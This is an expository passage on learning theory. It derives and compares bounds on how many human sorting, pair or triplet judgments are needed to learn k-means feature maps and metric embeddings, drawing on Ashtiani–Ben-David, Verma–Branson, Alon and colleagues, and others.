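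A cover over the whole file can be much smaller. For example, a file might have a million requests, and the class might contain every function that is 1 on at most 1,000 of them and 0 on the rest. Each function averages at most 0.001 over the file, so the function that is 0 everywhere is a 0.001-cover by itself. But for any sample of 1,000 requests, the class contains the function that is 1 on exactly those requests, which averages 1 on the sample and 0.001 over the file.

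Benedek and Itai used an infinite version of this class, which Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2021) describe in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*. This version contains every finite set of points between 0 and 1, and the whole interval. A single random example is enough to learn any of these sets. The learner outputs the whole interval if the example is in the target set and the empty set if it isn't. But uniform convergence fails for every sample size.

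This matters because maps that satisfy the uniqueness condition can behave in this way. Let A and B be two equal halves of a million requests, and let f map every request in A to 0.1 and every request in B to 0.9. For each set T of at most 1,500 requests, let f_T be the same map except that it sends each request in T to the opposite value. K-means under f_T then returns A and B with the requests in T moved to the other group.

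All these maps satisfy the uniqueness condition with η = 0.015 and ε = 0.1, because any grouping that misplaces 5 per cent of the requests scores at least 0.016 worse than the best one. They are also within 0.0012 of f on average, which is less than η/12, so f alone covers the class.

Suppose the user wants A and B, and sorts 3,000 requests. Whichever requests these are, some f_T swaps exactly half of them and no others. That map misplaces half the sample but only 0.15 per cent of the file, so uniform convergence fails for every sample of this size. Theorem 3 gives a sample size that doesn't depend on n, since the covering number is 1. But with a larger file, the same construction makes uniform convergence fail for larger samples too, so the theorem is false as stated.

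In this example TERM still does well, because every f_T fits the user's groups almost perfectly. It can fail if the user has a different grouping in mind and F contains one more map, f*. Suppose f gets the new grouping wrong for 40 per cent of the requests and f* for only 20 per cent. With 1,016 sorted requests, f misplaces about 406. Some f_T corrects exactly those and has a sample error of zero, so TERM selects it over f*, even though its true error is still almost 40 per cent.

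### A learner that avoids the problem

Choosing only among the maps in the cover solves this problem. Here the cover consists of f and f*, and 1,016 judgments are enough to pick f* with probability at least 95 per cent.

Anthony and Bartlett point out that a small cover gives a learning algorithm in this way, but that the learner usually doesn't know the distribution needed to construct it. The service centre's program avoids this problem because it has the whole file and can construct the cover before anyone sorts a request. If the distribution is known, a class of yes/no functions is learnable exactly when it has finite covers. *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2023) attributes this result to Benedek and Itai.

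The proof for this learner needs only Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. Suppose every map in F is (η, ε)-unique, and let T(f) again be the share of the file that f misplaces. The cover contains a map b′ whose grouping differs from that of the best map b on less than a share ε of the items. If the sample error of every map in the cover is accurate to within ε₁, the chosen map g satisfies

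T(g) ≤ T(b′) + 2ε₁ ≤ T(b) + ε + 2ε₁.

The required number of judgments is ln(2k!N/δ)/(2ε₁²), where N is now the number of maps in the cover over the whole file. Pdim(F) bounds ln N, so the sample complexity in Theorem 5 is correct if its hidden logarithmic factors include d2 and the uniqueness condition holds at a somewhat finer scale than the target error. Unlike the textbook theorem, this argument also covers sampling without replacement.

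The constants are large. Suppose there are twelve groups and ten outputs, each output from a class of pseudo-dimension 10, so that Pdim(F) = 100. Suppose also that η = 0.01 and the uniqueness condition holds at ε = 0.05. With ε₁ = 0.025, it takes about 990,000 judgments to guarantee an excess error of at most 10 percentage points with probability 95 per cent. Without constants or logarithms, the formula at the start gives about 2,900. The larger number is an upper bound, so much smaller samples may work in practice.

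It is less clear whether TERM itself satisfies the bound with Pdim(F). The swapped requests do not disprove Theorem 4, because that class has a pseudo-dimension of 1,500, which makes the required sample large. But the published proof relies on Theorem 3.

A finite pseudo-dimension guarantees small covers both on every sample and over the file. It remains to show that two similar maps also group the sample similarly, since Lemma 1 allows all the items on which they disagree to be in the sample. Bucarelli, Larsen and colleagues face a related difficulty in estimating clustering costs from a sample in *On Generalization Bounds for Projective Clustering*. They use covers that are accurate for each sampled item, because methods that preserve only the total cost do not work with their chaining argument.

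A direct proof shows that TERM works for linear maps. It avoids the gap by counting the possible groupings of a sample without using a cover.

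## How many sorted items a linear map needs

A linear map from d1 features to d2 outputs is a matrix with d1d2 entries. Each output is a weighted sum of the d1 features, so its class has pseudo-dimension d1, and d2 outputs give Pdim(F) = d1d2. Ashtiani and Ben-David put this into their general bound and obtain a sample complexity for linear maps of order

(k + d1d2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming that every map in the class meets the uniqueness condition.

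Suppose the service centre describes each request by 768 features, a common output size for neural networks that process text, and wants 64 outputs and ten groups. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 4.9 million sorted requests, even ignoring its constants and logarithms. But linear maps can produce far fewer groupings than one would expect from this number. Counting these groupings directly gives a smaller bound, which also applies to TERM, the best-fit learner, and doesn't need the uniqueness condition. The derivation below is not from Ashtiani and Ben-David's paper.

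### The borders between groups are flat

Under a linear map W, k-means puts item x in the group whose centre is nearest to Wx. The squared distance from Wx to the centre μᵢ is

‖Wx‖² − 2μᵢᵀWx + ‖μᵢ‖².

The first term is the same for every centre, so it has no influence on which one is nearest. The item therefore goes to the group with the highest score

sᵢ(x) = 2μᵢᵀWx − ‖μᵢ‖² = vᵢ·x + bᵢ,

where vᵢ = 2Wᵀμᵢ is a list of d1 weights and bᵢ = −‖μᵢ‖² is a single number. Two groups meet where their scores are equal. This is a linear equation in x, so the border is a straight line if there are two features, a plane if there are three, and the equivalent of a plane in higher dimensions.

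In the earlier example with four requests, the map that divides length by four makes k-means group the requests by mentions of a payment. The centres are then at (1.25, 0) and (1.25, 4), and setting the two scores equal gives the line "payment count = 2".

A multiclass linear classifier computes one weighted sum per class and picks the class with the highest sum. Every grouping that k-means can produce under a linear map also comes from such a classifier, which has k(d1 + 1) parameters (d1 weights and one constant for each of the k groups). This count does not depend on d2, the number of outputs of the map.

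### Counting the groupings with Warren's theorem

Each choice of parameters is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. For a given item and pair of groups, the points where the two scores are equal form a surface. The grouping can change only when we reach or cross one of these surfaces, so we need to know how many regions they create. There are usually far fewer regions than ways to choose one side of every surface. For example, ten straight lines divide a plane into at most 56 regions, although there are 1,024 ways to choose one side of each line.

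Warren's theorem, from 1968, extends this to surfaces defined by polynomials. Alon and colleagues use it to count the possible answers to triplet questions. *Coin Flipping in Dynamic Programming is Almost Useless* (2020) gives a version that also covers ties. If M polynomials in p variables have degree at most q, and M is at least p, then the number of different patterns of positive, negative and zero values is at most

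(8eMq/p)^p.

In our case, each of the n items in the file contributes one polynomial for every pair of groups, so M = nk(k − 1)/2. We can choose the variables in two ways:

- The weights and constants of the k scores. Then p = k(d1 + 1) and q = 1.
- The entries of W and of the k centres. Then p = d1d2 + kd2, and q = 2 because the score multiplies entries of W by entries of the centres.

Both counts are valid, so we can use the smaller one. Let G be the resulting limit on the number of groupings of the whole file. We now have a finite list of candidates, and the formula from the start applies:

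m ≥ ln(2G/δ) / (2ε²)

judgments ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that TERM misplaces at most 2ε more of the file than the best linear map does. Since ln G equals p times a logarithm, the sample size grows with the smaller of d1d2 + kd2 and k(d1 + 1).

The k! ways of matching groups with the user's piles do not increase this count, because renumbering the centres gives another point in the parameter space, which G already includes. Near-ties between k-means solutions do not invalidate the proof either, because it does not require similar maps to give similar groupings. If a map has several best groupings, the learner only needs a fixed rule for choosing one, since each comes from some set of centres.

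The bound treats the centres as free parameters, even though k-means calculates them from W and the file. Working out the grouping from W alone would mean comparing the k-means objective for up to k^n groupings. Warren's theorem would then give a value of ln G that grows in proportion to n, and the user would have to sort the whole file to meet the bound.

The count above depends on the file size n only through ln n. We can remove this dependence by bounding the capacity of the class, as *Improved Generalization Bound and Learning of Sparsity Patterns for Data-Driven Low-Rank Approximation* (2022) does for a different problem. For linear maps, once N is of order k(d1 + 1) ln k, Warren's bound on the number of labellings of N items falls below 2^N, the number needed to shatter them. The capacity is therefore at most of that order, whatever the size of the file.

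The exact capacity is smaller still. Adding the same weights to all k scores leaves every comparison unchanged, so only (k − 1)(d1 + 1) parameters are free. *Exact Natarajan Dimension of Homogeneous Multiclass Linear Predictors* (Liu and Li, 2026) proves that with at least three features and three classes, the Natarajan dimension is exactly one less than the number of free parameters. The theorem covers classifiers without the constants bᵢ, but we can include these by adding a feature that always equals 1. For 20 features and five groups, it limits the dimension to 83, compared with about 1,180 from Warren's theorem.

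### Why k − 1 outputs are enough

The flat borders suggest that the map does not need many outputs, and we can prove this for k-means itself. Suppose W has more than k − 1 outputs and k-means under W returns the grouping C. The k centres of C lie in a flat space of at most k − 1 dimensions, just as any three points lie in a plane. Let W′ be the map that applies W and then projects the result onto this space. W′ needs only k − 1 outputs.

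The k-means objective for any grouping under W has two parts, one from distances along the flat space and one from distances perpendicular to it. The centres of C all have the same perpendicular position, so the perpendicular part for C is the total spread of the file in those directions, which we call T. For any other grouping this part is at most T, since giving each group its own centre cannot increase the spread. Moving from W to W′ removes the perpendicular part, which lowers the objective by T for C and by at most T for every other grouping, so C is still the best grouping.

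In the example with four requests, k is 2, so one output should be enough. The map that divides length by four has two outputs. With this map, k-means groups the requests by payment, because the squared distances to the centres then sum to 1, compared with 4 for grouping by length. The two centres differ only in payment count. If we keep only the payment output, the sums become 0 and 4, so k-means returns the same grouping with a wider gap between the sums.

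Since the gap never shrinks, W′ also satisfies the uniqueness condition that W does, though its outputs may need rescaling. We can therefore replace d2 with k − 1 in Ashtiani and Ben-David's bound whenever d2 is larger. With 768 features and ten groups, nine outputs can produce every grouping that 64 can, and the figure falls from 4.9 million to about 692,000.

### What the formulas give

The table shows the number of judgments for ε = 0.1, with constants and logarithms dropped. The first result column gives Ashtiani and Ben-David's bound for the d2 shown. The other two come from the direct derivation, and we can use whichever is smaller.

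| Features d1 | Outputs d2 | Groups k | (k + d1d2)/ε² | (d1d2 + kd2)/ε² | k(d1 + 1)/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 5 | 4,500 | 5,000 | 10,500 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 40,500 | 50,000 | 10,500 |
| 768 | 2 | 10 | 155,000 | 156,000 | 769,000 |
| 768 | 64 | 10 | 4.9 million | 5.0 million | 769,000 |
| 768 | 768 | 10 | 59 million | 60 million | 769,000 |

These figures are useful for comparing classes but not for planning a study. For 20 features, five groups and a file of a million requests, the direct formula with every factor included requires about 306,000 judgments, rather than 10,500, for an excess error of at most 0.1 with probability 95 per cent. For 768 features and ten groups, it requires about 18 million, which is more than the file contains, so the guarantee is of no use.

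Ashtiani and Ben-David's general bound is sometimes smaller than the direct count. Suppose the designer allows only maps that re-weight the 768 features without mixing them. Each output then depends on a single weight, so Pdim(F) is 768 and the general bound gives about 78,000 judgments for ten groups. The direct count still gives 769,000, because it treats the positions of the centres as free. The general bound counts only the weights, because k-means finds the centres, but it requires the uniqueness condition.

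Reducing the number of features also lowers the figure. Before anyone sorts the requests, the learner can use the whole file to compress the 768 features to the 20 combinations along which the requests vary most. For ten groups, this lowers the figure from 769,000 to 21,000. However, the guarantee then compares the learner only with maps that use those 20 combinations, and the compression may have removed what the user cares about.

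The number of judgments falls much further if the designer chooses among fixed maps instead of fitting one. Suppose the designer prepares 50 maps, for instance from 50 existing programs, and uses the sorted sample only to choose between them. With five groups, each map has 5! = 120 matchings, so there are N = 6,000 candidates. *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 2* (van Erven, 2026) gives the finite-class formula as 2 ln(2N/δ)/ε², where ε is the excess error itself. For δ = 0.05, this gives about 620 judgments for an excess error of 0.2 and 2,480 for 0.1. These figures include all constants, so for 20 features and five groups, the 2,480 should be compared with the 306,000 for a fitted linear map. However, the best of the 50 fixed maps may fit the user much worse than the best linear map.

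### Lower bounds for learning a distance

All the results so far are upper bounds, so a better proof might lower them. Verma and Branson (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Learning Mahalanobis Distance Metrics*, prove both upper and lower bounds for a related problem. Their items belong to one of two classes, and the learner fits a square matrix M to D features. To fix the scale, they require that the largest factor by which M stretches any direction is exactly 1. They measure the error of M in two ways.

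The first is a distance-based loss. The learner sees pairs of items, and the loss penalises a pair from the same class if its squared distance exceeds a limit U, and a pair from different classes if its squared distance is below a higher limit L. The penalty rises with slope λ up to a maximum of 1. If no feature list is longer than B, then the number of pairs that suffices is of order

(λB²)² D ln(1/δ) / ε².

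For fixed λ and B, this is linear in D. Verma and Branson specify in the conference version that the pairs are independent, so m pairs use 2m labelled items.

The lower bound concerns learners that minimise the error on the sample, and it holds for ε and δ below 1/64. For some data, such a learner has an excess error above ε with probability greater than δ if it sees no more than

(D + 1) / (512ε²)

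pairs. With 768 features and ε = 0.01, that is about 15,000 pairs.

The proof places items at D + 1 points, all equally far apart. At each point, one class is slightly more common than the other, and the learner has to find out which. Pairs that include one point give almost no information about the majority class at another, so the learner needs enough observations of every point.

The two bounds are further apart than they look. In the full version of the proof, the slope λ is D/4, and with B = 1 this makes the upper bound of order D³ rather than D. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, asked whether it was realistic for the loss to depend on the dimension. The conference version states the lower bound with λ independent of D. Moving the points further apart by a factor of √D achieves this, but B² then grows in proportion to D, so the upper bound is still of order D³.

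### Why one bound has D and the other D²

Verma and Branson's second measure of error is the share of items that the best predictor from a fixed class misclassifies after the learner applies M. The sample size that suffices is of order D²/ε², ignoring logarithms, plus a term for the capacity of the predictors. They also prove a lower bound on the sample size that grows with D², up to logarithmic factors.

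The difference comes from how much of M each loss can detect. Let z be the difference between the feature lists of two items. Their squared distance is

‖Mz‖² = Σ aⱼₗ zⱼ zₗ,

where the aⱼₗ are the D² entries of MᵀM. This is a weighted sum, and its ability to fit random noise depends on the overall size of the weights, not on how many there are. Statisticians call this ability Rademacher complexity. Because M stretches no direction by more than 1, the squares of all the entries of MᵀM add up to at most D. That is where the single factor of D comes from.

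A flexible predictor can depend on each output of M separately. To cover all the possible combinations, Verma and Branson approximate M by a grid of matrices. Each matrix has D² entries, so the logarithm of the grid's size is proportional to D². Their lower bound uses predictors for which a change anywhere in M changes some prediction. A better proof therefore could not remove the D² for such predictors.

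K-means is much less flexible. It depends on a linear map only through k flat-border scores, so the direct count for a square map grows with kd1 instead of d1².

### Limiting the norm of the map

In practice, many features may be irrelevant. Verma and Branson express this through the squared Frobenius norm of MᵀM, which is the sum of its squared entries. With their scaling, a map that keeps r perpendicular directions at full strength and drops all others has a squared norm of r. Let d be the largest squared norm the designer allows. For the distance-based loss, they show that d can replace D in the upper bound. If d is 5, the bound for 768 features is about 154 times smaller. For the classifier-based error, they prove a similar result when the predictors are small neural networks with limited weights. The sample size grows with d, and D appears only in a logarithm.

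The designer usually doesn't know which d is right. Verma and Branson therefore let the learner consider all values at once and minimise the sample error plus a penalty for a large norm. They divide the permitted failure probability δ among the values of d, which adds only a logarithmic factor, and conclude that the number of samples need only be proportional to the d of the best map. This doesn't follow from their penalty, which is proportional to d and makes the number of samples proportional to d². A penalty proportional to √d gives the rate they state.

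A small norm doesn't always mean that few pairs are enough. The data in the lower bound require a map that keeps only one direction, so d = 1, but the learner still needs a number of pairs proportional to D. This is consistent with the upper bound, because λB² grows with D in that example. Replacing D with d helps only when the loss is gradual enough, relative to the spread of the data, that tiny differences in distance don't matter.

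### Experiments with irrelevant features

Verma and Branson also tested the effect of irrelevant features on three small standard data sets: Iris (4 features, 150 items), Wine (13 features, 178 items) and Ionosphere (34 features, 351 items). They added as many as 500 features of correlated random noise and trained two algorithms that were popular at the time. Large margin nearest neighbour (LMNN) brings items of the same class closer together than items of different classes, by a margin. Information-theoretic metric learning (ITML) keeps the learned distance close to one that the designer supplies. The researchers trained on 70 per cent of the items, classified test items by their three nearest neighbours, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

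Without an added norm penalty or an informative starting distance, both algorithms soon did no better than ordinary distance on the unweighted features. This is not surprising, because Iris with 150 noise features has 154 features, so MᵀM has 11,935 separate entries to fit from 105 training items.

A norm penalty made LMNN considerably more accurate. ITML did even better, losing almost no accuracy as the noise increased. But this version of ITML started from a distance that used only the most discriminating feature, which excluded much of the noise before training began. The experiments support the general advice to restrict a map when there are many features and few labels. They do not test the constants in the bounds, and they use class labels from data sets rather than a person's judgments of similarity.

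### How far the k-means bound could fall

Ashtiani and Ben-David give no lower bound for their protocol, and none follows directly from Verma and Branson's results. One of Verma and Branson's bounds is on the number of pairs and assumes a penalty that depends on a fixed distance scale, whereas k-means returns the same grouping if every distance is doubled. The other relies on predictors that k-means cannot reproduce.

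Results about linear classifiers don't settle the question either. Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2025) show in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* that when no classifier in the class fits perfectly, the number of labels needed for small ε is about the Natarajan dimension divided by ε², up to logarithms. For k-class linear classifiers that is roughly kd1/ε², in line with the direct count. But k-means under a linear map can produce only some of these classifiers. With a single feature, for example, a linear map with one output can only stretch or flip the line, so k-means returns the same grouping every time (unless the map sends everything to zero). The learner therefore needs no judgments, even though k(d1 + 1)/ε² is 1,000 for five groups and ε = 0.1.

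We can, however, adapt the idea behind Verma and Branson's proof. Suppose the file contains d1 kinds of request in equal numbers, with many copies of each kind. Each kind has a different feature equal to 1 and all others equal to 0. The user sorts the requests into two piles inconsistently, so that for each kind, slightly more than half of the copies go in one pile and the rest in the other. A linear map with one output can divide the kinds into any two groups by sending one group to 0 and the other to 1.

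The best map assigns each kind to the pile that holds most of its copies. If that pile holds a share ½ + a of them, the learner needs about 1/a² judgments on the kind to identify the pile reliably. With far fewer, it gets a constant fraction of the kinds wrong, and its excess error is proportional to a. So any learner needs on the order of d1/ε² judgments to reach an excess error of ε.

Each of these maps keeps a single direction, so limiting the norm would not reduce the number. The uniqueness condition would not reduce it either if η is small enough, because each map places its two groups on two separate points.

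For two groups, this lower bound matches the direct upper bound up to constants and logarithms. For more groups, the upper bound is larger by about a factor of k. With 768 features, ten groups and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is of order 77,000 judgments and the upper bound of order 769,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The lower bound describes the worst case, in which judgments about one kind of request give no information about the others. A real file in which similar requests have similar features may need far fewer judgments.

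## Judgments given as pairs and triplets

In the protocol described so far, the user places each sampled item in a group. Many researchers ask for simpler judgments instead, such as whether two items belong together, or which of two items is more like a third. Each of these judgments takes little effort but provides less information than placing an item in a group.

### What each answer carries

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A question with N possible answers gives at most log₂ N bits.

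| Judgment | Possible answers | Bits at most |
|---|---|---|
| Which of five groups does this item belong to? | 5 | 2.3 |
| Do these two items belong together? | 2 | 1 |
| Which of these two is more like the third? | 2 | 1 |
| Which of these three is the odd one out? | 3 | 1.6 |

Sorting 200 items into five unnamed groups gives at most about 460 bits of information, because there are about 5^200/120 ways to do it. The sorting also determines whether each of the 19,900 pairs belongs together, but most of these answers follow from others. If A belongs with B, and B with C, then A belongs with C. A well-chosen set of 205 pairs determines the rest, with 195 linking the members of each group and 10 separating the five groups.

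Mistakes spread in the same way. With 40 items in each group, putting one item in the wrong group mislabels 79 pairs, 39 with items from its correct group and 40 with items from the wrong one.

We therefore can't treat the pairs as 19,900 independent judgments. Suppose we use them to estimate how often a fixed map is wrong about pairs in the whole file. If they were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would put the estimate within 1 percentage point of the truth, with 95 per cent confidence. But 200 items can be split into only 100 pairs that share no item, and the version of the inequality for averages over all pairs gives the same bound as 100 independent judgments would, which is 14 points.

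This dependence makes guarantees for learned distances harder to prove. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) reports that the problem had received very little attention. One early approach it describes relies on stability, meaning that replacing one training example barely changes the learned distance. Verma and Branson avoid the difficulty by assuming the pairs are independent.

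A researcher can make this assumption true by drawing each pair afresh from the file. The direct count of groupings under a linear map then applies unchanged, since each candidate grouping is either right or wrong about a pair. But when there are many groups, even unrelated groupings agree on most pairs, so the same ε allows more misplaced items. With ten equal groups, misplacing 10 per cent of the items at random changes only about 4 per cent of the pairs, so ε has to be 0.04 instead of 0.1. By the 1/ε² formula, a researcher then needs about six times as many pairs as placements.

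Sorting 200 items into five equal groups answers about 1.2 million of the 3.9 million possible triplet questions, those in which exactly one of the two candidates shares a group with the third item. It doesn't answer the others, such as which of two billing questions is more like a third billing question. Triplets can capture these finer differences, but they are an inefficient way to convey a grouping. Even if every answer gave a full bit, it would take about 460 answers to convey what the user did with 200 placements.

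### Known items and new items

Researchers use triplets for two learning problems that are easy to confuse. In ordinal embedding, the learner gives each of n items without features a position in d dimensions, so that the distances match the user's answers. In metric learning, the items have features, and the learner fits a map from features to positions.

Ordinal embedding gives positions only to the items in the collection. If a learner has positioned 200 photographs of food, the judgments used to place them don't determine where a new photograph should go. A learned map from features to positions can place the new photograph without more judgments.

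We can also treat ordinal embedding as a special case of metric learning, as *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics* (Jain, Mason and Nowak, 2017) does. One way is to give each item its own feature, which equals 1 for that item and 0 for all others. A linear map then has one column of d weights for each item, and this column is the item's position. A new item adds a column that none of the earlier answers depends on.

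### Counting the answers that positions can produce

Alon and colleagues prove that the number of triplets needed to place n items in d dimensions grows with the smaller of nd and n². As before, it also grows like 1/ε if some placement fits every judgment, and like 1/ε² otherwise. The result holds for any distribution of triplets.

Consider a triplet that asks whether x is nearer to y or to z. The answer depends on the sign of

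Σⱼ (xⱼ − yⱼ)² − Σⱼ (xⱼ − zⱼ)²,

where j runs over the d coordinates. This is a polynomial of degree 2. The n items have nd coordinates in total, so m triplets give m polynomials in nd variables. By Warren's theorem, these have at most (8em/nd)^(nd) patterns of positive and negative signs. This limit is below 2^m, the number needed to shatter the triplets, once m exceeds about 7.3nd.

The n² limit holds for every distance function, regardless of how many dimensions it needs. We call x the anchor of the triplet above. Among any n² triplets, at least n share the same anchor. For each of those n triplets, we can draw a line between the two candidates. There are at most n − 1 items other than the anchor, so some of these n lines must form a closed loop. Answers that make each item nearer to the anchor than the next around the loop contradict one another, as in the earlier example with three questions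 about the cat. Since no distance function can give those answers, the class cannot shatter the n² triplets.

For the lower bound, Alon and colleagues use d of the n items as landmarks and place each one at distance 1 from the origin along its own axis. Every other item x is the anchor of d − 1 triplets, each comparing its distance to landmark 1 with its distance to another landmark j. With the first coordinate of x set to ½, x is nearer to landmark 1 if its coordinate j is 0 and nearer to landmark j if that coordinate is 1. We can choose each coordinate separately, so every combination of answers is possible. This gives a shattered set of (d − 1)(n − d) triplets.

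With 200 items in five dimensions, placements of the items can shatter (match every possible pattern of answers to) some set of 780 triplets, but no set of more than about 7,300. Ignoring constant factors, learning a placement whose error rate is within ε = 0.1 of the best possible takes about 100,000 triplets if no placement fits perfectly, and 10,000 if one does.

Fewer triplets are enough if the user's notion of similarity is a grouping, so that two items are either alike or not. Alon and colleagues show that the number then grows with n instead of nd, regardless of the number of groups. The candidate chosen in each answer must be in the same group as the anchor, so each answer links two items. After n answers, some of these links must form a loop. All the items in a loop belong to the same group, so one of the answers follows from the rest.

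But this doesn't help the service centre. For ε = 0.1, even a perfect fit takes about 10n triplets, ignoring constants, while the staff could sort the entire file with n placements. Without features, the learner can't extend the answers to requests that the user hasn't judged.

Alon and colleagues also suggest dividing the items into clusters with an existing program, then learning distances between the clusters. This replaces n with the number of clusters, but the learned distances can't distinguish two items in the same cluster.

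Other kinds of comparison have similar bounds. The upper and lower bounds are of the same order for questions about four items, such as whether A and B are more alike than C and D. If the user picks the most similar item from a longer list, the upper bound rises by a factor of at most about the logarithm of the list's length. It can rise even though each answer can carry more bits, because the learner also has to predict the answers to these harder questions.

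The counting proof gives no practical way to find the positions. Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, analyse a method that a computer can run, using triplets with random errors. Their bound requires the number of triplets to grow like dn ln n, which is only a logarithmic factor more than the count above.

They also examine whether the answers determine the positions. Adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves all comparisons between distances unchanged, so even exact differences between squared distances don't directly give the distances. Requiring the items to fit into a few dimensions determines the constant, and therefore determines the positions up to a rotation, reflection or shift of the whole arrangement.

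Simulations suggest that far fewer triplets can be enough. In *Comparison-Based Framework for Psychophysics* (2019), the accuracy of several embedding algorithms stayed about constant as the number of items, n, grew, provided that the number of triplets grew as 3n log₂ n. For 200 items, that is about 4,600 triplets, or 23 per item. The data sets were artificial, with answers computed from the items' known positions.

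### Requiring a margin

Many of the hardest triplets are near-ties. Suppose instead that in every triplet the farther candidate is more than 1 + α times as far from the anchor as the nearer one. With a margin of α = 0.2, for example, it is more than 20 per cent farther away.

A margin lets us reduce the number of dimensions. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, any n points can be mapped into about ln n/α² dimensions with distortions small enough to preserve the answers. Alon and colleagues used this to show that the VC dimension is at most of order n ln n/α², whatever the original number of dimensions. Their lower bound was of order n/α, and they asked whether the logarithm was necessary for large margins.

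*Optimal VC Dimension of Contrastive Learning with Margin* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound of order n/α² for α up to 1, and of order n for larger margins, so the ln n factor isn't necessary for any margin. The proof reduces the number of dimensions to one instead of ln n/α².

The first step is to project all the items onto a line in a random direction. Let u be the vector from the anchor to the farther item, and v the vector from the anchor to the nearer one. The projection preserves the answer if u still looks longer than v on the line. The probability of this is at least

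(2/π) arctan(1 + α).

The worst case is when u and v are perpendicular. Without a margin, the formula then gives ½, which is no better than guessing. With a margin of α = 0.2 it gives 0.56, with α = 1 it gives 0.70, and for every α up to 1 it gives at least ½ + α/5. Since this bound holds on average over all directions, some direction preserves at least that share of the answers.

The second step shows that positions on a line cannot fit random answers this well. By the earlier result with d = 1, placements on a line have a VC dimension of order n. If we decide the answers to m triplets by tossing a coin, the fraction matched by the best placement on a line is expected to exceed one half by at most order √(n/m). This excess is smaller than α/5 once m is a large enough multiple of n/α².

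Suppose the class could shatter this many triplets with margin α. Some placement, perhaps in many dimensions, would satisfy all the coin-toss answers. Projecting it onto a suitable line would still satisfy at least a fraction ½ + α/5 of them. But no placement on a line satisfies that many, so the class cannot shatter the triplets with margin α.

A cruder version of the second step, which combines Warren's theorem with Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, gives explicit numbers. The class cannot shatter more than about 95n triplets for α = 1, or 3,500n for α = 0.2. The count without a margin gave 7.3nd, so with these constants a margin of 0.2 improves the guarantee only above about 480 dimensions.

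Arvanitakis and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order n/α², which holds when α is at least 1/√n and at least 1/√d. For 10,000 items in 100 dimensions, that means α ≥ 0.1. They again place landmarks on separate axes, at distance 1 from the origin. The remaining items form pairs (i, j), and each triplet compares i's distance to j with its distance to one landmark. With α = 0.05, there are 25 landmarks. Each coordinate of i is 0.2 if the corresponding landmark should be nearer than j, and −0.2 if it should be farther away. Each landmark is then √1.6 or √2.4 from i, while j is √2 from i. With 1,025 items, this gives 500 pairs and a shattered set of 12,500 triplets.

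Reducing the margin α can only make the class richer, so if d is at most n, the VC dimension for α below 1/√d is at least of order nd. The earlier upper bound without a margin is of the same order. For margins up to 1, the VC dimension is therefore of order n times the smaller of d and 1/α².

This result has two practical limits. Random questions about real items often include near-ties, which have no margin. A learner may also need an improper predictor, which is a rule for answering triplet questions that need not correspond to any set of positions. Such a rule may not be usable with k-means, which requires positions.

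### Fitting a linear map to triplets

To cover new items, we need results about maps on features. Shen (2025, *Towards Efficient Contrastive PAC Learning*) points out that the guarantees of Alon and colleagues cover only a finite set of items, and studies linear maps instead.

Earlier results by Jain and colleagues (2017) also concern linear maps. If the map has d1 features and d2 outputs, and the items are spread evenly in all directions, on the order of d1d2/ε² triplets suffice, up to logarithmic factors. In general, their upper bound matches a lower bound up to logarithmic factors. For 768 features, 64 outputs and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 4.9 million triplets.

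That matches the figure from Ashtiani and Ben-David's formula for sorted items. We reduced that figure to 769,000 for ten groups because k-means separates groups only with flat boundaries. The reduction doesn't apply to triplets, because to answer arbitrary triplet questions the learner needs the distances along all 64 outputs, including those that don't affect the grouping.

Jain and colleagues show that having only a few relevant features doesn't reduce the number of triplets needed in the worst case. Their lower bound holds even under a constraint that favours maps using few features, and it matches the upper bound for low-rank maps in general. (The rank of a map is the number of independent directions it keeps.) In their simulations, the constraint helped slightly when the true map used few features.

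Their guarantee covers error only on triplets from the same fixed set of items that supplied the training questions, and it requires more items than features. The map can position a new item, but the theorem doesn't bound the error on triplets that include it.

Shen draws new items for each triplet and assumes a margin: under the true map W, the two squared distances in every triplet differ by at least 1. Let r² be the sum of the squared entries of W, and κ the length of the longest feature list. The number of triplets that suffices is then of order

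(1 + r²κ²)² ln(d1/δ) / ε².

The number of features appears only in the logarithm, so going from 768 features to 7,680 adds about a fifth to the number of judgments needed. However, r² tends to grow with the number of directions the map keeps. Shen's method is also efficient. Squared distances are quadratic in W but linear in the entries of WᵀW, so the learner can fit that matrix by convex optimisation, which avoids poor local solutions.

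### Kernels and effective dimension

A linear map may be too simple for human judgments. Using a kernel usually makes the map nonlinear in the original features. A kernel is a function of two items that equals the dot product of two much longer feature lists, which the computer never has to write out. The map is linear on these longer lists. For example, one kernel corresponds to adding every product of two features to the list. With the Gaussian kernel, the lists are infinitely long.

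Tatli, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Metric Learning in an RKHS*, give the first guarantees for learning such maps from triplets. An RKHS, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space, is the space that contains the long lists. Each triplet uses three new items, so the guarantee covers items outside the training data. It also removes the requirement that there be more items than features, even for ordinary linear maps.

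They measure error by a loss that rises gradually as an answer becomes more wrong. Let s be the steepest slope of the loss, B the length of the longest feature list, and L the map. The designer limits the Frobenius norm of LᵀL to at most λ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk, meaning the average loss of the fitted map minus that of the best map allowed, is at most

sB²λ (24 + 12√(2 ln(2/δ))) / √m.

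The published version has 4√6 (about 9.8) instead of 24 because its proof combines six terms incorrectly. The error doesn't affect the rate. The number of triplets grows with λ², which Tatli and colleagues interpret as the square of an effective dimension.

The reason for this reading is easiest to see with an ordinary linear map L. If the feature lists have length 1 and point in random directions in d1 dimensions, the two squared distances in a triplet typically differ by only about 1/√d1. To make the differences about 1, LᵀL has to multiply everything by √d1, which makes its Frobenius norm d1. The number of triplets is therefore of order d1², which is also the number of entries in a d1 × d1 matrix.

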